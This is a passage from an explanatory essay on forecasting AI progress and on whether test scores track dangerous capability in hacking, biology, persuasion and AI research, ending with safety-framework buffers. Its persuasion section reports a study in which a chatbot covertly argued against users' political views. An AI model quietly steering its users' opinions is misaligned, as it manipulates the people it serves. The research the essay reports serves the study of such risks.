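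Byrnes explained why nobody had found the new design yet by comparing it to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in number theory that remained unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. A proof made with AI settled it in November 2026. The problem is still a good example of how long a discovery can take, but its solution is evidence against another of his predictions, that language models would help find the next design only in the way search engines and programming tools do. If current systems turn out to be good at research, the replacement he fears could arrive sooner.

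### LeCun and Sutton on what is missing

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the industry is taking the wrong approach. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports his argument that language models seem smart because they handle language well, but are helpless in the physical world. He wants AI to have a "world model", which predicts the state of the world after an action the system is considering. The system can then simulate different actions and choose the best one. LeCun said in April 2026 that almost none of the current AI agents could predict the results of their actions.

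In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he gives a fuller list, asking for systems that learn world models from the senses, keep a consistent memory, plan, reason, and are controllable and safe by design. He expects human-level AI to take a long time, because for 70 years AI has proved harder than people thought. At Brown, he said that at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path to it.

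Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he objects that a language model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training, never change while people use it. He argues that the world is vastly more complex than any mind in it, partly because it contains so many other minds. No system can learn in advance everything it will need, so it has to keep learning. Javed, his former student, gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet.

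Developers can't simply leave training switched on, because updating a network on one new example tends to damage what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton thinks this can be solved by giving each weight its own learning speed, so that most weights barely change, and by continually adding new units with random weights to keep the network varied. He and Javed also want systems to form their own abstractions, use them to build a model of the world, and plan with that model.

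Sutton and LeCun both reject language models as a complete route to AGI, but their outlooks differ. Sutton considers a mind of the kind he wants "within reach", and Javed thinks that in five to ten years one with a trillion parameters might run on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Both Sutton and LeCun also have a financial interest in alternatives to language models. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised over a billion dollars to pursue world models, and Sutton and Javed have founded a company called Oak Lab. Companies that sell language models have a financial interest in defending them.

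### The lists against the systems of late 2026

The table sets the main items on these lists against what leading systems can do.

| Missing ability | Who names it | Systems of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from experience after training | Sutton | Mostly missing |
| Lasting memory | LeCun | Partly supplied by notes and summaries |
| Predicting the results of actions and planning with them | LeCun, Sutton | Present in puzzle games, unproven in everyday physical settings |
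| Forming its own abstractions | Sutton | Some signs in puzzle games |
| Coping with the unfamiliar | Sutton | Much improved, but hard to test |
| Reasoning | LeCun | Strong in mathematics and programming, uneven elsewhere |
| Learning a new skill quickly, from little data | Byrnes | Present within a single game, missing in training |
| Handling the physical world | LeCun | Robotaxis in some cities, no general household robot |
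| Running a large project without help | Byrnes | Missing |
| Safety by design | LeCun | Missing, since developers still rely on further training |

Continual learning is the clearest remaining gap. The closest example Javed could name was Cursor, a programming tool that collects data from many users and then updates its models in one batch. He considers this an inefficient form of continual learning because one user can't teach a private copy of the model anything. Some ARC contestants used test-time training, which also changes a model's weights, but only for the puzzle it is solving.

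Memory is different because developers have partly worked around its absence without changing the architecture. A model by itself still has no persistent memory, which Smith (2025) lists among the aims of LeCun's company, but on ARC-AGI-3 a better harness made up for much of this within a game. A list of the abilities a design lacks can therefore be accurate and still overstate how much redesign AGI will need.

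Planning with a learned model of the world has advanced further than the critics say. Sutton said, while admitting the claim might be odd, that no AI system both learns a model and plans with it. DeepMind's MuZero did both in 2019 for Go, chess and dozens of Atari games, without being given the rules. Javed's narrower claim, that no system does this with abstractions it has discovered for itself, is easier to defend. But even that looks less secure now that GPT-6 Astra, in the ARC-AGI-3 games, has invented its own shorthand for each game and planned with it. These games are small worlds with fixed rules, though, and LeCun is mainly concerned with the messy physical world.

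LeCun's complaint still has force when it comes to the physical world. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) quotes him calling language models essentially useless for video and industrial sensor data, and he pointed to the absence of household robots and of cars that can drive themselves anywhere. But most definitions of AGI concern cognitive work. If a system could do all the work that people do at a computer, its poor performance at physical tasks such as cooking would matter much less to most forecasts.

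Data efficiency depends on whether one measures it during training or afterward. Byrnes observes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot within hours, with no engineering project to prepare them. Astra's efficient play on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that it can also learn quickly once a game starts. But developers train language models like Astra on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. People are also prepared by a long childhood and by evolution, and researchers disagree about how much of that preparation to count.

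Sutton has doubted that current systems can handle unfamiliar problems since at least 2025, when he discussed on the Dwarkesh Podcast how poorly their architectures generalise beyond their training. Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3's private games suggests real improvement, unless OpenAI had trained it on similar games. Byrnes's company test is the furthest from being met. The best agent on the Remote Labor Index still fails more than half of its freelance projects, even though each comes with a client's written brief.

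### Christiano's case for known methods

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that AGI might need no fundamentally new idea about intelligence, a possibility he called "prosaic AGI". Researchers would still improve the details, but the result would be recognisably the same kind of system as the neural networks of the time.

He put the chance above 10%, which sounds low now but was enough to argue that safety researchers should prepare for it. He noted that over the previous thirty years, learning algorithms with lots of computing power had done surprisingly well compared with methods that depended on understanding how to think. He guessed that someone in 1990, if forced to describe how AGI might work, could reasonably have given the same cluster of methods a 10–20% chance.

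Christiano also argued that if AGI comes soon, it is more likely to come from known methods, simply because there is less time to invent new ones. Some invented numbers show how this works. Let q be the chance that known methods are enough, a the chance of AGI within ten years if they are, and b the chance if they aren't. Then

chance of AGI within ten years = q × a + (1 − q) × b.

With q = 50%, a = 65% and b = 25%, the total probability of AGI within the decade is 45%. Known methods account for 32.5 of those 45 percentage points, or 72%, so someone who learned that AGI would arrive within the decade should raise q from 50% to 72%. The value of b is close to what Byrnes's range of 5 to 25 years implies, since spreading the probability evenly over that range puts a quarter of it before year 10.

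The same formula shows how much the critics' arguments should change a forecast. If LeCun persuades someone to lower q from 50% to 10%, the total falls from 45% to 29%. It falls to 11% only if that person also lowers b to 5% because they think a replacement is unlikely to come soon. An argument for a long wait therefore has to show both that language models will stall and that their replacement will take a long time to invent. Bensinger's point about ignorance applies fully to the second claim, since nobody has made that invention yet.

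Christiano also expected later designs to share many techniques with current ones, even if they needed a new idea. If so, AGI will likely contain something like a language model along with parts that nobody has added yet, an outcome that is left out when the only options considered are that language models will become AGI or that they are a dead end. In a discussion at the World Science Festival, one critic of scaling said that most recent progress had come from the harness, which he described as classical symbolic AI with its loops and conditional rules. He meant this as a sign of failure, but it hardly matters for forecasting, because a mixed system that could do nearly all cognitive work would still be AGI.

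The record of scaling mostly supports Christiano. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the computing used for language models grew about ten-million-fold in roughly a decade. An earlier study estimated that better methods improved efficiency 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Throughout, the basic method of training large neural networks by gradual adjustment stayed the same.

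Richard Sutton's classic 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues that methods which improve with more computing eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Sutton now thinks language models fit this argument in one way, because they use enormous amounts of computing, and go against it in another, because they depend on a finite supply of human text. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and has since started his own company, said in November 2025 that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what AI can do. He expected progress to depend on research again, as it had before 2020.

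### What changed in 2012, 2017 and 2024

AI researchers have changed their methods several times in recent memory. The changes were large enough to throw forecasts off by a few years, but much of the earlier work carried over each time.

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet photo-labelling contest. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measures the jump in years of earlier progress. The best entry's error rate had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, and another drop of that size would have brought it to 23.4% in 2012. AlexNet's error rate was 16.4%, or 15.3% for a version with extra training data. The 16.4% result is 7 points better than expected, or about three years of progress at the earlier rate. Measuring progress by the reciprocal of the error rate, which gives more credit for removing the last few mistakes, makes it six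 years. Both estimates are shaky because the contest had run only twice before.

Other researchers switched to deep learning almost at once. According to Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?*, only one or two entries used it in 2012, and nearly all did the following year. Researchers could keep using the same photos, labels and contest. They could also use existing hardware, since AlexNet's designers trained it on two gaming graphics cards. But years of work on hand-designed ways of describing an image mostly did not carry over. Few experts expected the switch, and Brooks conceded as much about the many who had written off neural networks.

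The next big change was the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 for machine translation. It replaced the LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time, with a design that compares all the words in a passage at once. Gundlach and colleagues trained small versions of both. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a modern transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If the trend holds up to the scale of the largest models of 2017, an LSTM would need about 77 times as much.

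So the new design's advantage grew with scale, which makes early comparisons misleading. Suppose a new design is only as efficient as the old one in small tests, but its relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in computing. With a million times the computing, it would be 2⁶, or 64, times as efficient as the old one. A forecaster who compared only scores in the small tests would see no reason to switch, but comparing how fast the scores improved would give some warning, because that difference shows up in small models too.

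Later refinements mattered much less. When Gundlach and colleagues undid four of the main changes developers had made to the transformer since 2017, performance improved with scale at nearly the same rate as before. They could account for a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold by 2023. The switch to transformers contributed 352-fold, and a better balance between model size and training data contributed 3.7-fold. Because such gains multiply, their shares are best measured with logarithms, which put these two changes at 88% of the total ((log 352 + log 3.7) ÷ log 3,360). These figures are extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the ones people use.

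The 77-fold gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers is large, but AI also gets more efficient in ordinary years. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, collects three estimates of the yearly gain, all roughly three- to fourfold. At threefold a year, the switch was equivalent to about four years of normal progress (log 77 ÷ log 3). MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a much faster rate, about twentyfold a year, for matching what an existing model can already do. At that rate, the switch was equivalent to about a year and a half of progress.

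Sutton admits that neural networks' skilful use of language was "totally unanticipated", because symbolic methods had dominated work on language. He didn't foresee that scaling would achieve this, even though he had spent his career on learning systems and had made the general case for scaling them.

The third change began in 2024 with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of trend line on four measures of progress. On three of them, including METR's time horizon, the best fit was one line for ordinary models and another for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of earlier data.

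Nearly everything in earlier models carried over to reasoning models this time. They are still transformers that first learn from text. Developers added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and more computing while the model works. Christiano partly expected the use of reinforcement learning, writing in 2016 that superhuman AI built from known methods would most likely learn that way. The gains Epoch measured were mainly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and Epoch warns that progress in other work may not have sped up as much.

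Efficiency figures may miss the most important effect of such a change. A reader commenting on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* argued that training on checkable answers had made advanced mathematics and long agent tasks possible, though both were far out of reach for GPT-4. If the old design could not have done a task with any affordable amount of computing, calling the new design some number of times more efficient understates the difference.

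### Sudden jumps in other technologies

Three changes within one field are a small sample. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) looked for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends, using the same measure as for AlexNet. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Twelve of the 38 (32%) had a jump equal to more than a century of progress that also stood out clearly from the earlier trend. AI Impacts had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than an average.

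It is hard to turn these jumps into a base rate for AI, because the result depends on whether they are counted per year or per data point. The clear century-sized jumps occurred about once per thousand years of each trend, which implies a 2% chance of one in twenty years (1 − 0.999²⁰). But they also made up 1.4% of all new data points. A trend in AI might easily have 50 new data points in twenty years, which implies a 51% chance (1 − 0.986⁵⁰). The first figure is probably too low, because many of the trends include long periods when hardly anyone was trying to make progress. The second is probably too high, because it counts each minor new model as another chance for such a jump. AI's own trends in the survey were fairly smooth. Neither AlexNet nor any chess program from 1984 to 2018 produced a jump of ten years.

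The individual cases are more useful than the average. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains why the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for sixteen years, but they couldn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing, so the first flight added all that improvement to the record at once.

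The first intercontinental missile did the same in 1957. It could have delivered a weapon from Moscow to New York in about 24 minutes, while a plane took about 14 hours. Grace points out that someone watching rockets could have predicted the jump. Rockets were improving faster than planes, and any missile that can coast that far must travel extremely fast.

A new AI design could follow this pattern. It might improve quickly on simple tasks while language models still lead every well-known benchmark, then overtake those models soon after it learns to use language at all. The gap between language models and human ability contains no information about such designs, so anyone worried about the scenario Byrnes describes would need to track how fast obscure designs are improving.

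Jumps can also be less useful than they look. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, carried short messages far faster than ships. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so anything over about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by sea, and the cable failed after about a month. The *Great Eastern*, a ship about five times as heavy as any before it, lost money for years. Nuclear weapons were a different kind of jump. They released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as earlier explosives, and they depended on physics that was only a few years old. The cortex may contain a surprise on that scale for AI, as Byrnes believes, but nobody can estimate a base rate for such discoveries.

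### Where the gains of 2026 came from

Whether the present design is stalling depends partly on what caused the large gains of 2026, which public evidence only partly explains. Epoch's April analysis traces the faster trend to reasoning models. But within the same few months, developers began using more computing power when models answer, more reinforcement learning and longer written reasoning, so Epoch can't tell how much each contributed.

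Better data probably matters too. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a reduction in the computing needed to train a model to the same ability, whether the reduction comes from algorithms or data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that better data caused much of the progress usually credited to algorithms, though it relies on its author's experience and offers little detailed evidence. If that is right, progress could slow when good data runs short, even with plenty of computing and clever researchers.

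The ARC-AGI-3 tests at least separate the effect of the model from that of the harness, the software around it. Switching from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra raised the best score by more than changing the harness did, though both effects were large. This is evidence that recent progress has not come from the harness alone, but also that the harness matters.

We can't tell from a score how OpenAI built the better model. If Astra is a larger or better-trained version of its predecessor, known methods were still producing big gains in late 2026, which strengthens Christiano's case. If OpenAI changed the architecture in some important way, a later design has already begun to replace the one LeCun and Byrnes criticised, and their lists of what it lacks may need to be rechecked from the start.

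## Test scores and dangerous capability in practice

People could use AI to cause serious harm long before anyone builds AGI. Developers and governments rely heavily on test scores to detect that risk. In hacking, biology, persuasion and AI research, there is now some evidence from outside the tests about whether the scores measure it accurately.

### Hacking

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and described it as a leap in hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could secure their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing that included up to $100 million in credits. Sceptics suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several hacking tests and that its release had not caused a catastrophe.

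Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. A hacker has to find a flaw in a program and then exploit it to do something the program's owner never allowed. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

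The older scores understated progress on exploitation. The two models had looked similar partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, and partly because several of the benchmarks were close to saturation. The difference became clear only on newer, harder tests. Even on one of these, a model that scored 65% might have done everything possible, because the benchmark's creators estimated that only 60–70% of its flaws could be exploited in the required way.

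Epoch was much less sure that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws, because no unsaturated benchmark measured this. It found that serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also funded a lot of searching, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, heavily checked software that AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. Epoch concluded that the model's main advantages here were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. Those could still make a large practical difference, since people have to check each report.

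Simulated attacks are closer to real ones. The British AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step attacks. According to Epoch, Mythos Preview took over one of the institute's simulated networks in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had taken over that network before. But the journalist Tom Quinn reports that the institute could not determine whether Mythos Preview could meaningfully attack well-defended systems.

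AI hacking had already done some harm before Mythos Preview. Fox points out in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the International AI Safety Report discussed AI hacking largely hypothetically in 2025, while the 2026 edition described real incidents, including partly autonomous attacks by state-level actors. That edition came out two months before Mythos Preview, so attackers did not need the best model. Nobody has shown how much extra damage the jump in models' ability to exploit flaws has caused. Defenders got Mythos Preview first, and the outcome depends on whether they can repair flaws faster than attackers can use them.

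### Biology

AI overtook biologists early on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test covers how to solve practical laboratory problems. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own areas scored 22.1%. The human score is low partly because test-takers must pick every correct statement in a list. Developers still use the test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, covers only the questions without images, on which experts scored 21.1%. That leaves out 172 of the 279 questions, even though biologists often have to judge by eye whether an experiment is going well.

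A high score shows that a model knows a lot, but an attacker has to be able to use that knowledge. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little biology experience eight sets of written and computer tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with access to AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The AI models alone often outscored the novices who used them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Nearly 90% of participants said that the models' safeguards caused them little difficulty.

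The results were very different in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI and the internet or the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the novices worked without human guidance on tasks that model the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The AI models had their safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

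Nine successes are too few to show that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Combining all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A moderate effect is therefore still plausible, though one as large as in the written tests seems unlikely.

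In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 specialists and forecasters with strong records to predict the trial's results. On average, they forecast that novices would have a success rate of 27% on the three core tasks with AI and 12% without it. They overestimated how well both groups would do and how much AI would help.

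Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often don't know when an answer is wrong or what to ask next. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. These findings fit the view that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by watching and doing.

A reanalysis in November 2026 attributed more of the poor results to the models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, read the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks. In one task, people had to choose the right materials before starting the practical work. The original study counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right ones, but only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 succeeded. The success rate at the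 practical stage may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56). Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants.

This makes the 2025 result a poor guide to the present, but it doesn't show that novices with a 2026 model would succeed, because the reanalysis included no new laboratory work. Trials of novices also miss the harm that experts could do with AI. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* notes that AI agents let experts test and refine far more designs than before. Experts who already have laboratory skills may gain more from AI than beginners do.

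### Persuasion

AI is now more persuasive than some of the world's best debaters, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people in Britain how far they agreed with a policy, had them discuss it by text with a person or an AI, and asked again. The persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI moved opinion by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for the elite debaters and 4.7 for ordinary people.

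The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. Its lead seems to come from the number of checkable claims it can fit into a conversation, which was about 37 at full speed and 12 when it was slowed down. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. The slowed-down comparison might be the better test of whether AI argues more skilfully than people, but a campaign or a fraudster would have no reason to slow the AI down.

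AI also persuaded people to donate money. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any of it to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. But five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and people's effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

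Researchers paid people to have these conversations. To test a chatbot that has to wait for a chance to persuade, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four ordinary weeks, one group's chatbot began to argue against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks of this, support had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, with a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. In another group, the chatbot openly tried to change users' minds, and a single conversation moved support by 21 points.

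The covert chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it do so, even though the researchers had chosen a topic with many openings and added features to create more. The mentions also had little effect. Assignment to the covert chatbot raised the share of people who heard its argument by 51 percentage points, and hearing it moved them by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations on the more sensitive measure that Velez and colleagues used. The product, 0.51 × 0.068 ≈ 0.035, is close to the overall effect of 0.034. If everyone had heard the argument, the effect would still have been only about a fifth of the 0.36 from one open conversation.

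A company could have its chatbot persuade more forcefully, but users would be more likely to notice. Even this restrained version made people rate the chatbot as more biased and less worth recommending. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, so a model trained for covert persuasion might do better.

The test of debating skill therefore greatly overstates how easily a company could quietly change its users' politics. It may be a better guide to the risk of scams, where the fraudster starts the conversation and needs to succeed only once. The fading that Hackenburg and colleagues found would not help a victim who had already sent the money.

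### AI research

An AI that is good at AI research could help close every other gap sooner. Programming is a large part of that research, and in early 2025 many people assumed that AI was already making programmers much faster. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 16 developers working on software projects they had known for an average of five years. The study randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to either allow or forbid the use of AI.

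The developers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Their own experience was therefore as misleading as a benchmark score could have been. The result applies to people who knew their projects extremely well and probably had less to gain from AI than a newcomer would.

METR, which ran the trial, started a larger one in August 2025. It had around 40 developers and 300 completed tasks by that autumn, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). But in February 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported that the data had become unreliable, mainly because more and more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI.

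Suppose half of all developers finish tasks in half the time with AI and the other half gain nothing. The average time saving is 25%, but if everyone in the first half refuses to join, the trial will measure a saving of zero. The real selection was surely less extreme, but it probably also lowered the measured saving. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis, estimated a speed-up of 6% across the sample and 25% for the developer who gained most. METR thought developers were probably gaining more from AI than a year earlier, but called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more (quoted in Birchtree, *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, 2026).

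Comparing two AI models avoids the problem, since nobody has to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot covered one task with an easily measured goal, and it did not measure how either group would have done without AI.

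METR has also tried to measure the effect on a whole company. Over 11 weeks in 2026, its researchers examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the central estimate.

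Speeding up programming doesn't speed up other work equally. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 companies and found that AI made programmers more productive, but the gains did not fully carry through to the software the companies produced. When programmers used AI agents, their colleagues spent longer reviewing code and sent more of it back. Suppose a project takes 60 hours of writing and 40 of review. If AI halves the writing time but review grows to 50 hours, the project takes 80 hours instead of 100, which makes it only 1.25 times as fast.

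The 2025 trial is therefore good evidence that AI models with high test scores had not yet made experienced developers faster, but it no longer describes AI research accurately. Later evidence suggests that AI does speed up this work, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Kinniment and colleagues concluded in November that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

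### Danger before human parity

None of these abilities requires an AI that matches people at everything. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims that AGI is near, doubts that Mythos is AGI but regards the question as a distraction, because AI can cause harm without being AGI. His position shows that someone can accept the danger without expecting AGI soon.

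*If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, an essay from early 2025, quotes a joke that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis before it could reliably plan a weekend trip to Boston. The essay argues that AI improves fastest at tasks where success is easy to measure, because developers can train it on them. Success at exploiting a software flaw is easy to measure because the attack either works or fails. Running a business for years or knowing when to ask a colleague for help is much harder to score.

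Dangerous capabilities tend to arrive sooner when AI's abilities develop unevenly, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose AGI requires 20 separate abilities, and each will arrive at a random time in the next 20 years. On average, the last of them arrives after about 19 years. A dangerous capability that needs only three of them arrives after 15 years on average. If there are four such capabilities that share no required abilities, the first arrives after about 11 years on average. If a human accomplice can supply one of the three abilities in each case, the first arrives after about 8 years, when AI still lacks more than half of the abilities AGI requires.

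In practice, abilities don't arrive independently, and a particular dangerous capability may need one of the last to arrive. If making a biological weapon depends on hands-on skill, for example, an AI that can't teach that skill or substitute for it will be of limited use to a novice. But the calculation still shows why the average gap between AI and people is a poor measure of danger. An attacker needs only one complete set of abilities, and the AI's weaknesses outside that set don't matter.

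A missing step can also prevent harm even when a model scores well. The novices in the laboratory had models that outscored virologists, but the novices often used the wrong materials. The covert chatbot could have won an argument, but its users hardly ever started one. A test score usually covers one step, such as giving a correct answer or making a persuasive case. To estimate the risk, testers also need to know whether a person can use the answer, whether the attack reaches its target and whether anyone is defending the target. The weakest step can change quickly, as it did in the biology trial, where better models had removed some of the mistakes within about a year.

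### The gap as a safety margin

Many AI developers have published safety frameworks, which set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous. A typical framework names a threshold, a level of ability that would be unsafe without stronger safeguards. Because tests are imprecise and take time, the developer acts at a lower level, and the distance between the two levels is the buffer. The developer also needs to test often enough that a model doesn't cross the whole buffer unnoticed.

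Suppose a company measures a dangerous ability on a scale where the threshold is 100, and it starts strengthening safeguards when a model reaches 80. The work takes three months. A model scores just under 80, so the company doesn't start the work, and it tests again six months later. If ability rises by 2 points a month, the model will score about 92 on the next test and about 98 by the time the safeguards are ready, so the 20-point margin is just big enough.

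Now suppose progress doubles to 4 points a month, which is roughly METR's central estimate of the change at Anthropic. The model passes 100 after five months, a month before the next test. In general,

longest safe interval = buffer ÷ points gained per month − months needed for safeguards.

The tests may also underestimate what a model can do, because elicitation can change a score enormously, as the ARC-AGI-3 results showed. If the company's tests underestimate the model by 10 points, the real buffer is half the size the company assumes.

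| Points gained per month | Error in the test | Real buffer | Longest safe interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 20 points | 7 months |
| 4 | None | 20 points | 2 months |
| 2 | 10 points too low | 10 points | 2 months |
| 4 | 10 points too low | 10 points | None |

In the last row, the model crosses the threshold after two and a half months, before the company could finish its safeguards even if it started immediately. More frequent testing can't solve this, so the company needs a bigger buffer or safeguards built in advance.

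Sudden jumps also use up the buffer. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws. At 2 points a month, a lead of that size adds 14 points. With a test every six months, a model line that had just passed one test at 80 could reach 106 by the next, with 12 points from the trend and 14 from the jump.

Early frameworks based intervals like these partly on growth in computing. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better methods as well as more hardware, and at least every three months. In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. If hardware use grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold, and a fourfold increase takes about six months (log 4 ÷ log 15 ≈ 0.51 years).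 At that rate, Anthropic's three-month limit would usually have triggered tests first. Anthropic extended that limit to six months in October 2024. Companies revise these policies often, so these figures may not match current rules.

As long as AI models did worse than experts on written biology tests, companies could use that gap to help rule out serious risk. In an essay published by METR (2026), one of the laboratory trial's organisers writes that this no longer works, because AI now beats experts on most such tests. The tests did give an early warning, since models passed the experts before the trial found any clear benefit to novices. But once a model scores higher than the experts, the tests can't show how much margin is left before it poses a serious risk.

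Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's own trials, in which novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon, contributed to its decision to give the model stricter protections. Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it had not established that it had. A buffer should prompt action at this stage, provided the safeguards are ready.

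Laboratory trials give better evidence but are much slower. The one with 153 novices cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to prepare and run, and companies released four new frontier models while it was under way. The organiser therefore proposes running such trials about twice a year, using them to check the quicker tests that companies give each model, and building safeguards before a trial shows they are urgent. This plan works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release. A company that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download can't do that, so it needs to be sure of its safety margin before release.

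## How forecasts based on the gap have fared

A safety margin is reliable only if the forecast of progress behind it is, and some AI forecasts are now old enough to check. Some of the longest predicted timelines came from measuring how far AI had come and assuming it would cover the remaining distance at the same speed.

### How far a field has come

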